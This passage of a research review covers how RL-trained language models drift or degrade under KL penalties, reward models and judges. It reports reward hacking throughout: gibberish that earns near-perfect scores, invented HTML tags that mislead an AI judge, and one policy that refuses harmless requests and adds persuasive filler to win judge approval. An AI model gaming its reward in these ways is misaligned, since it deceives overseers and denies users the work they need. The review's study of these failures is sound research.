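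The same split appeared in real output. They measured what share of the reference translation's words the sender produced, by part of speech. Adding the language model raised this share from 22% to 55% for the word "to", from 36% to 84% for full stops and from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the". The share barely changed for nouns (38% to 39%) and verbs (17% to 18%), and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. Common tokens easily raise a text's likelihood, and the sender overused them. It also filled its messages with quotation marks, which are frequent in language-modelling data but rare in captions.

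Adding images restored some of the content, raising the share for verbs to 26% and for adjectives to 33%. The image network had learned its word meanings from human captions and stayed frozen, so those meanings could not shift along with the receiver's. One sender without the image term used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose reference translation contained "child", although no training text linked the two words. Lee and colleagues saw no such swaps in the runs that combined the language model with images.

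Training with images produced a modest gain of 1.1 to 2.0 points of English BLEU, and runs of the same method sometimes varied by about as much. The gain is more believable because it appeared with all four language models tested. Likelihood scores did not reflect it, since the sender trained without images wrote slightly more probable English than the one trained with them, even though its translations were further from the reference.

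In RLHF, the reference model for the KL penalty normally reads the prompt as well as the output. A frozen copy of the pretrained sender would probably give "punk" a very low probability after a French sentence about a child, so the penalty would discourage the change of meaning too. Lee and colleagues did not test that. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried a KL penalty in the same game, but the reference was again a language model that saw only English. Both the German and the English came out worse than with no penalty. They attribute this to the half of the penalty that rewards spread-out probabilities, since keeping only the likelihood term gave better results than training without any constraint.

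### Learning from a drifted teacher

The main proposal of Lu and colleagues was to let an agent drift for a while and then have an undrifted copy learn from it. They call this seeded iterated learning. It borrows from research on how human languages evolve, where each generation learns from a limited number of examples and tends to lose irregularities that are hard to pick up. In the translation game, one round works like this:

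1. Copy the current sender and receiver, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for 4,000 steps, with nothing to protect the English.
3. Have the teacher sender translate French captions, taking its most likely word each time.
4. Train the student sender to imitate those translations, for only 200 steps.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver for 300 steps to understand it.

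The new students start the next round. The imitation phase needs to be short so that the student has time to learn the regular parts of the teacher's behaviour, including better translations of captions, but less time to memorise its oddities. In most rounds, a language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

Lu and colleagues averaged five runs per method. They passed gradients from the receiver back through the sender's word choices instead of using the noisier policy-gradient updates of the 2019 study, but the English still drifted. The last column of the table gives the share of messages from which an image-matching network picked the right photograph out of 20.

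| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents only | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Task training only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Task training, capped length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 18.9% |
| Human translations mixed in, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
| Human translations mixed in, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Human translations mixed in, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
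| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and kept the English at its original level, but a simpler remedy did almost as well. Mixing in supervised training on human translations at a weight of 1, much as Lewis and colleagues had done with dialogues, scored within a point of it in German and slightly better on both measures of English. Seeded iterated learning made the messages more probable than the pretrained sender's, but the photographs were no easier to identify from them.

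Human judgements were less decisive. Twenty-two people compared pairs of translations. They preferred seeded iterated learning to the pretrained sender in 60% of pairs when they could see the French and in 41% when they saw only the English, but neither result was statistically significant. They clearly disliked the output of unprotected task training in both tests.

In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that the two remedies differed in longer runs. Under the mixed method, English quality suddenly and reproducibly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human translations more weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and it lowered the task score. Around the time of the collapse, the gradients from the task and from the human text began to point in opposite directions, which may have caused it.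 Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but left the sender worse at predicting human translations. Training the teachers with the mixed method, while the students still learned only by imitation, also avoided the collapse and recovered some of that predictive ability.

### Why one pretrained start was not enough

In one experiment, Lu and colleagues switched off seeded iterated learning after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with task training alone. Each time, the English score immediately began to drop sharply, while the German kept improving. They conclude that drift is "not a result of some unstable initialization point." At each switch, the sender wrote good English and had already adapted to the captions, so its starting point was about as favourable as possible. It still drifted because the task reward did not favour staying near that starting point.

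The starting weights still matter. The same researchers compared random and pretrained weights in a much simpler game, where a sender describes objects to a receiver using a small artificial language. The pretrained agents had seen only 10 labelled objects and got about 65% of the words right. Training them on the task alone raised their task success on unfamiliar objects and, by a smaller amount, brought their messages closer to the language they had been taught. Agents with random weights did only slightly worse at the task, but they invented their own language, which had almost nothing in common with the intended one.

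A random start therefore does not have to lead to the joint decline that Lee and Lim saw. These agents could earn reward with any code they shared, and the starting weights influenced which code they settled on. In RLHF, a randomly initialised policy cannot earn reward with just any code, because the reward model has learned from human text and does not adapt to the policy.

If drift resumes whenever protection stops, one response is to keep returning to the pretrained weights. Lu and colleagues tried starting each new student from them, but the task score soon stopped improving. Noukhovitch and colleagues' Elastic Reset (2023) is a gentler version. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights during training. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy's weights with this average, then resets the average to the pretrained weights.

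Each new average starts at the pretrained weights and moves towards the policy, so every reset takes the policy part of the way back to those weights. If the average moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each step, for example, the pretrained weights still make up about 37% of it after 100 steps. The policy loses some of its reward at each reset, but Noukhovitch and colleagues found that it recovers quickly and reaches a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. The method gave the best results to date on a small pivot-translation benchmark, beat every baseline on a film-review task that imitates RLHF, and improved a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B.

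The last two results matter because most RLHF has no receiver learning along with the sender, a setup that makes drift unusually easy. If periodic returns help even without such a receiver, a single pretrained start leaves room for improvement in that setting too. The results do not show that every unprotected run would end in unreadable text.

Newer language models can still drift severely in multi-agent training. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that discuss which player is an imposter and then vote. When the constraint towards natural language was too weak, all the trained models began writing random tokens within a few iterations and stopped improving at the game. Some models also put the tokens for game actions into their discussions, because rewarding those tokens as moves had made them more likely everywhere.

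### Frozen encoders in text games

Freezing the pretrained network goes further than any reset because the weights never change. *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) tested this in games that describe a scene in words and offer a list of actions. The agents read text but do not write any, so the study offers no direct evidence on fluency. A language model, the encoder, turns the scene and each action into vectors, and a smaller network learns from the game's rewards which action to choose. The researchers either froze the encoder or trained it on the rewards too.

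The frozen encoders reached higher training scores than the reward-tuned ones, both in household tidying games and in the 1977 adventure game *Zork*. Gruppi and colleagues gave exact scores only for the frozen encoders and plotted the others as curves. The table compares two frozen encoders, ALBERT and RoBERTa, with older pretrained word vectors and with a hash function, which gives each text an arbitrary vector. Scores run from 0 to 1, and "new words" means games whose vocabulary did not appear in training.

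| Encoder | Medium, familiar words | Medium, new words | Hard, familiar words | Hard, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash function | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Word vectors | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Frozen ALBERT | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Agents could learn the medium-difficulty games without any information about word meanings, but that information helped a lot once the words changed. On hard games with new words, the frozen language models did no better than the older word vectors.

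Gruppi and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the reward-tuned encoders to "semantic degeneration". Tuning RoBERTa on *Zork* moved its vector for "bloody axe" towards the one for "kitchen", because the two appear together in a rewarded part of the game. When the researchers reworded the game's descriptions with paraphrases or synonyms, the tuned agent's score fell while the frozen agent's held steady. The tuned encoder had specialised in the game's exact wording, even though it started from the same pretrained weights as the frozen one.

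Loss of meaning may not explain the whole gap in training scores. While the encoder changes, the network that chooses actions receives a different vector for the same scene from one episode to the next, which makes it harder to train. Freezing can also reduce performance when the pretrained network itself has something to learn. In the 2019 translation game, a frozen sender kept all its English, but the German score reached only 22.37, more than 5 points below the best run in which the sender could change.

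## OpenAI's 2019 experiments with and without a KL penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started every policy from pretrained GPT-2, but this alone did not prevent degenerate text. A policy trained without a KL penalty wrote gibberish that received a nearly perfect score. When they trained with the penalty, people usually preferred the policy's text to GPT-2's.

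### Tasks, comparisons and the reward model

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, the policy continued a book excerpt with 24 tokens of text that had to be either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. In two others, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Before the style tasks, the researchers trained GPT-2 further on ordinary text from the same book collection, so the policy started out fluent in that kind of text.

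Labellers read an opening with four continuations and picked the best continuation. About 5,000 choices were enough for each style task, while the best summarisation models used 60,000. The choices were noisy. When picking the most positive continuation, two labellers agreed 38% of the time and two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time, while random picks would agree 25% of the time.

The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer that gives each text a single score r. The researchers trained it to raise the probability of the labeller's choice b among the four texts. This probability is exp(r_b) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. They then rescaled the scores so that those for GPT-2's own text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

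### A penalty that adjusts itself

The policy trained with PPO on the reward minus the KL penalty. Runs with the same penalty weight λ sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and let the weight change during training:

λ_new = λ · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

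If the target is 10 and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 12, e is 0.2 and the weight rises by 2%, the maximum for one step. The targets were 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. At 10 nats, a typical output sampled from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

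The KL penalty was meant partly to keep the policy near text that the reward model could judge. In the style tasks, it also helped define the task. The researchers asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so a run without it had no term that favoured coherence.

### What the policy wrote without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues studied the penalty under controlled conditions by replacing the human judgements with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that a text was positive. When they let the policy move further from the reference model, its reward rose but its text became less natural.

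The published samples from a run with no penalty show two continuations for each of three openings. All six are an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" One of the openings asks whether a man was really on an aircraft that exploded, so the policy was no longer responding to its prompt. The policy's mean score was about +8, meaning the classifier gave the text a 99.97% probability of being positive. This is the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues later derived for training without a penalty.

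Adding an entropy bonus, a reward for spread-out probabilities, made the samples varied but not readable. They included phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and the mean score was again about +8. Unlike a KL penalty, the bonus has no likelihood term to penalize gibberish. That term was also the useful half of the penalty in Lu and colleagues' translation game.

These samples show that a pretrained start does not by itself prevent degenerate text, even after extra training on suitable books. They do not contradict Lee and Lim's narrower claim about joint decline, because the reward rose as the text became degenerate. But they show that Lee and Lim's account of earlier RLHF is incomplete, since a pretrained policy lost its fluency without the penalty. The evidence is limited to a few samples from one kind of reward, with no run from random weights for comparison.

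When the policy was trained with the penalty and a reward learned from people, labellers preferred its text to GPT-2's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% of the time for descriptiveness. They preferred it to text from a policy trained on the review classifier 77% of the time.

The summaries were fluent too, but mainly because the policy copied whole sentences from the source, which it did 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit posts. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit, but the researchers disagreed with them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labellers picked any summary that copied because this let them work very quickly.

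### The reversed reward

In another run, the policy wrote fluent text that was as bad as possible. While reorganising their code, the researchers had introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people would rate lowest. They write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy kept to natural language. Presumably the penalty was reversed twice, once with the whole training signal and once on its own, so it still discouraged the policy from moving away from the reference model.

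The instructions for the sentiment task told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. Explicit text therefore scored highest under the reversed reward, and the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that with an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, any labeller could have halted the training.

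The penalty worked as intended in this run, since explicit text can be ordinary English. With the reward reversed, the optimal policy gives each text a probability proportional to β(y) · exp(−R(y)/λ). The reference model β still gives fluent text a higher probability, while the other factor now raises the probability of the text that people like least. A developer who checked only perplexity could have missed the problem. Fluency and agreement with human wishes come from different parts of the objective, and the 2019 experiments produced both gibberish that earned a high reward and fluent text that went against human wishes.

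### Overoptimisation against a stand-in for people

The gibberish scored well because the classifier had not been trained to judge such text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this kind of error grows as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then trained the policy on a proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score.

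The policies were GPT-3 models that had also been trained on human demonstrations. The KL penalty was zero in all but one set of experiments, so most of the paper covers reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained model and uses no penalty.

The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, the gold score follows

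R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d).

The curve peaks at ln d = a/b − 1. It returns to the starting score at ln d = a/b, where d is e times as large as at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and places it at a larger d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

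A larger policy did not postpone the decline. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The larger policy started with better answers and had less room to improve. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about scale, but it shows no sign that starting from a stronger model delays the decline under a flawed reward.

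Overoptimised text is not always gibberish. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without further training. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado and its debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisier than the averages, and the gold score for this one recovered at larger n.

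Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn to score longer answers higher because longer answers were always better in its training data. Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. If the errors were independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would still raise the gold score, but more slowly, because some of the high scores would be due to luck.

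### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its start. A heavier penalty made the policy settle closer to its start but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so the effect was like stopping the training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that these results could be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the policy's movement in the runs without a penalty.

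This is consistent with the 2019 gibberish if those runs optimised the reward too far. Text from a policy that starts from a pretrained model improves at first, and a developer can keep it from getting worse by penalising the policy's distance from the pretrained model or by stopping training in time. Early stopping needs a reliable measure of quality, because the proxy score doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

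*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy. Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the reference model but limited its exploration. A method that instead suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable reached a higher peak gold score.

### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

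A policy can also exploit a flawed reward while staying very close to the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the measured reward into the true quality of a text and an error, and studies the case where the error is heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of the error exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t, so extreme errors are rare but not negligibly so.

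Suppose that the reference model's text exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³. Now take a policy that copies the reference model except that it exceeds t with probability 10/t. Since those outputs each earn more than t, they raise the mean reward by about 10 or more, whatever t is. Their cost in KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the log of how much it has grown:

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
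|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, and the same argument works for gains other than 10. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the log grows as fast as the share of outputs shrinks, so the KL divergence stays near 10 nats.

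Nearly all of this policy's outputs are the reference model's ordinary text. So unless true quality is itself heavy-tailed, the policy's average true quality is no better than the reference model's, despite the high measured reward. Its average fluency would hardly change either, so a small KL divergence does not show that every output is sound.

The closed-form optimum fails in the same case, because a heavy tail makes the normalising sum Z infinite for every λ. In practice Z is finite, since a real model generates texts of limited length, but the problem remains if the rewards get large enough.

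Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would always find such a policy. With a fixed penalty weight, they think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, perhaps with some gain in quality. They consider the failure more likely when training holds the KL divergence to a target, as the 2019 controller did. They prove the opposite result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In that case, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound.

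They then examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed a heavier tail.

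Light tails should prevent overoptimisation if the errors are independent of quality, but Gao and colleagues observed it anyway. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, and that the texts a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. The starting weights and short training runs may explain the rest, though the paper tests neither.

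### Training without the penalty since 2025

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, and much recent training of reasoning models uses one. In *DAPO* (2025), a system for training them, a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. *DAPO* omits the KL penalty, arguing that long reasoning has to move far from the starting model anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives a more general reason for dropping the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only near its training text, but a rule that checks answers remains valid however far the policy moves. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

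The advantage depends on the checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several ways of checking answers during training on mathematics. Training remained stable with a rule-based checker, but when the checker was a trained language model, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgements after about 450 iterations and training eventually collapsed.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training Qwen 2.5 models with and without a KL penalty under three kinds of reward. Its proposed method, gradient regularisation, uses no reference model. It penalises large gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. For learned reward models, the paper reports win rates against reference answers, with GPT-4.1 Nano as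 the judge. For the other rewards, it reports accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
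| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a rule supplied the reward, the penalty didn't help, and it held back the smallest policy. With a learned reward model, the penalty helped at every size, even though the researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate, which should have kept the unpenalised runs from reaching their worst text. The most dramatic failure came with the judge, when the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems even though the judge was given the correct answers. The smaller policy's text filled up with brackets and invented HTML tags, which misled the judge. So in 2026, a policy that starts from a pretrained model and trains without a penalty can still end up producing degenerate text if it can exploit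 the reward.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. Policies trained on judges that score without first reasoning mostly reached those judges' maximum score of 9, while their scores from the gold judge fell sharply, even with a KL penalty. These results may differ from those of Ackermann and colleagues because of the tasks, the length of training or the weight of the penalty, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best weight in each setting.

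When Liu and colleagues used judges that reason before scoring, they read the resulting text and found that one policy was refusing harmless requests and adding material that persuaded the judges to approve. These judges had seemed to solve the problem because the gold judge's scores rose too. Most of the policy's text was readable English that no user would want, as with the reversed reward in 2019.

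Even a pass-or-fail check can have flaws, and then the penalty can help or hurt. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies checks that accept some wrong answers. Among the answers that pass, a strong penalty keeps the policy's mix of right and wrong close to the reference model's. In one setting, training without the penalty made the wrong answers rarer, and a strong penalty cancelled that improvement, lowering accuracy from 98% to 82%. In other settings, training made the wrong answers more common, so keeping the reference model's mix would have been better.

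## Text tasks started with and without supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained starting model can be either the base model or a version already trained on the task with supervised fine-tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers for two epochs, then used the result as both the starting model and the reference model. They also mixed 10% pretraining data into the fine-tuning because it helped PPO later. Lee and Lim credit pretraining with preventing degenerate text in earlier work, but if such runs also needed supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuning was partly responsible.

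### Seven tasks with separate scores for naturalness

Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022) made the broadest early comparison in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* They built RL4LMs, an open-source library for training language models on rewards, and used it on seven writing tasks. They used the smallest GPT-2 to continue film reviews and T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, for the other tasks. Both models were small even by 2022 standards.

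For each task, they scored task preference (whether the text meets the task's requirements) separately from naturalness. The last column of the table shows whether they concluded that supervised fine-tuning was needed before reward training.

| Task | Required text | Examples of task measures | Naturalness measure | Supervised start needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive ending for a film review | Sentiment classifier | Perplexity under GPT-2 | No |
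| CommonGen | Sentence using a list of words | METEOR, share of words used | SPICE | Yes |
| CNN/Daily Mail | News summary | ROUGE, METEOR | BERTScore | No |
| ToTTo | Description of table cells | PARENT, BLEU | BLEURT | Yes |
| WMT-16 | German translation of English | BLEU, ROUGE | BERTScore | No |
| NarrativeQA | Answer about a story | ROUGE, METEOR | BERTScore | Yes |
| DailyDialog | Reply in a conversation | METEOR, intent classifier | BERTScore | No |

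Only the film review task uses perplexity to score naturalness. SPICE, BERTScore and BLEURT compare the output with a reference text, so a fluent sentence about the wrong thing would get a low naturalness score. Ramamurthy and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to rate text from five of the tasks.

In the benchmark runs, the starting model is always the reference model too, so a task that seems to need a supervised start may instead need a supervised reference. Ramamurthy and colleagues lean towards that explanation. They argue that when the pretrained model is bad at a task, the KL penalty rewards the policy for staying close to a model that writes nonsense.

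### Sentences from a list of words

Supervised fine-tuning helps most on CommonGen. The automatic scores below are for policies trained with METEOR as the reward. NLPO is a variant of PPO that the paper introduces.

| Training | Required words used | METEOR | SPICE | Human rating: coherence | Human rating: common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 0.203 | 0.115 | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| PPO from pretrained T5 | 79.7% | 0.220 | 0.161 | 2.84 | 3.03 |
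| NLPO from pretrained T5 | 82.0% | 0.235 | 0.173 | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Supervised only | 94.5% | 0.321 | 0.299 | 4.39 | 4.21 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 97.7% | 0.327 | 0.295 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 97.4% | 0.326 | 0.292 | 4.25 | 4.16 |

In the published samples, untrained T5 mostly repeats the list it was given, which is why it used 91% of the words but made so little sense. In early runs from this starting point, the policy also learned to repeat the list, since that earned reward. The researchers then subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the output overlapped with phrases in the prompt, but the problem persisted. For the words apron, cut, hat, kitchen and sausage, the NLPO policy wrote "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat". Runs that started from the supervised model did not need this penalty.

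Runs that started from the pretrained model also lasted twice as long and had a looser limit on KL divergence, which gave them more opportunity to go wrong. But the gap in human ratings is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

One result resembles the joint decline that Lee and Lim reported, but it came from a pretrained model. When T5 was trained with NLPO on CIDEr, an overlap measure that gives more weight to distinctive phrases, its CIDEr score fell from 6.20 to 3.96 and its SPICE score fell from 0.115 to 0.103. But the fall in SPICE was no larger than the standard deviation of SPICE across runs. The training reward also included the deduction for copying, and T5 copied a great deal before this training, so the full reward may have risen even though CIDEr fell.

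After supervised fine-tuning, reward training made the policy use more of the required words, but people rated the purely supervised model highest. Its lead over NLPO was not statistically significant. The apron example suggests why people didn't prefer the reward-trained models. The supervised model left out the word "hat" and wrote a sensible sentence about a man cutting sausage. With PPO added, the policy used every required word and wrote "A man cutting sausage from a hat on an apron in the kitchen."

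### News summaries and what T5 already knew

On news summaries, reward training from pretrained T5 matched supervised fine-tuning on some measures. With METEOR as the reward, PPO raised ROUGE-L from 0.247 to 0.276, the same score as the supervised model. Combining PPO with supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.293. Human ratings of coherence were 3.73 for pretrained T5 without further training, 3.94 after PPO, 4.25 after supervised fine-tuning and 4.21 after both.

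The pretrained start looks worse on factual consistency, which a separate automatic measure estimated by checking summaries against their articles. Before reinforcement learning, pretrained T5 and the supervised model both scored 0.654. All six combinations of algorithm and reward ended lower when they started from pretrained T5 (0.527 to 0.636) and higher when they started from the supervised model (0.722 to 0.743). So without supervised fine-tuning, T5 could learn to write summaries that overlapped more with the reference summaries but were less faithful to the articles.

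The other measures don't measure quality well here. Copying the article's first three sentences scores 0.333 on METEOR, higher than any of the trained models. The human raters did not have to read the whole article, and they gave human-written summaries only 3.89 for coherence.

Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute the pattern across tasks to how well the model performs before any further training. Reward training could build on T5 when it could already do something useful, as with summaries, but supervised fine-tuning worked better on tasks where T5 mostly failed, such as CommonGen and ToTTo. Google trained the original T5 partly on labelled examples, including CNN/Daily Mail summaries and English-to-German translations, so the "pretrained" start for those two tasks probably already included some supervised training. This may be a simpler explanation for the pattern.

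Combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning generally helped, but on DailyDialog, policies that skipped supervised fine-tuning did better, probably because the supervised model was poor.

### Film reviews at different distances from GPT-2

GPT-2 can already continue a film review, so this task is a cleaner test of whether starting from a pretrained model keeps text fluent. The reward came from a classifier that scored how positive the 48-token continuation was. The researchers trained with Ziegler and colleagues' self-adjusting penalty at three different targets for the KL divergence, and also with no limit on the divergence. The results are averages over five random seeds. The last column gives the share of two-word sequences in all the output that are distinct, so a lower number means more repeated phrasing.

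| Starting model | Reward training | KL target | Sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | – | 0.489 | 32.2 | 29.4% |
| Pretrained | PPO | 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 29.7% |
| Pretrained | PPO | 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 28.6% |
| Pretrained | PPO | 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 27.8% |
| Pretrained | PPO | No limit | 0.838 | 41.9 | 19.7% |
| Supervised | None | – | 0.539 | 35.5 | 31.2% |
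| Supervised | PPO | 0.1 | 0.626 | 35.0 | 30.7% |
| Supervised | PPO | No limit | 0.796 | 42.9 | 23.3% |

The published formula computes the divergence per token. On that reading, a target of 0.1 allows about 4.8 nats over a whole continuation, roughly half of what Ziegler and colleagues allowed for their sentiment task.

Without the penalty, the policy learned to write stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. For example, one prompt is about the bleak realism of an Ingmar Bergman war film, and the continuation recommends "these movies" three times and adds several star ratings. The entropy of the word pairs fell by 1.85 bits, equivalent to choosing from a pool about 3.6 times smaller. Some of this also happened with the penalty, as in a sample from an NLPO policy that ends with "Highly recommend" twice and "A must see" twice.

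This is much milder than the gibberish from Ziegler and colleagues' run without a penalty, perhaps because training lasted only 50 rounds of updates. Human readers noticed the change but did not find the text unreadable. They rated coherence at 3.60 for GPT-2 without further training, 3.46 after PPO with the penalty and 3.16 after PPO without it. Their sentiment ratings rose from 3.10 to 3.58 with the penalty and 4.36 without it. The problem is easier to see across a hundred endings, because a single enthusiastic one gives a reader little reason to object.

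Supervised fine-tuning on positive reviews did not replace the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy that started from the fine-tuned model ended with about the same perplexity as the one that started from plain GPT-2. It kept somewhat more variety but earned less reward.

The discount factor affected fluency almost as much as removing the penalty did. The classifier scores the text only at the end, and a discount factor below 1 reduces how much of that score the earlier tokens receive. At 0.95, the first of 48 tokens gets about 9% of the final reward. Raising the factor to 1, so that every token gets full credit, increased PPO's perplexity from 33.5 to 41.0 but its sentiment score only from 0.605 to 0.651. Two runs with the same starting weights and reference model can therefore differ a lot in fluency.

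### How NLPO masks unlikely tokens

GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens at every step, and Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that this enormous choice was a main cause of unstable training. Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO) narrows it. The algorithm keeps a second copy of the policy, the masking policy, and refreshes it only every few updates. When the policy is about to write a token, NLPO does the following:

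1. It ranks the possible tokens by their probability under the masking policy.
2. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, usually 0.9.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and samples from those that remain.

For example, if the masking policy gives five tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, only the first three remain available, because together they reach 0.95. The policy being trained cannot sample the other two, so it cannot learn whether either would earn a high reward.

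The gains on film reviews were small. At KL targets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, NLPO reached sentiment scores of 0.564, 0.582 and 0.611, with perplexities between 33.5 and 33.8. These results are within the run-to-run variation of PPO's. Tuning how often the masking policy refreshed improved NLPO a little, to a sentiment score of 0.637 and a perplexity of 32.7.

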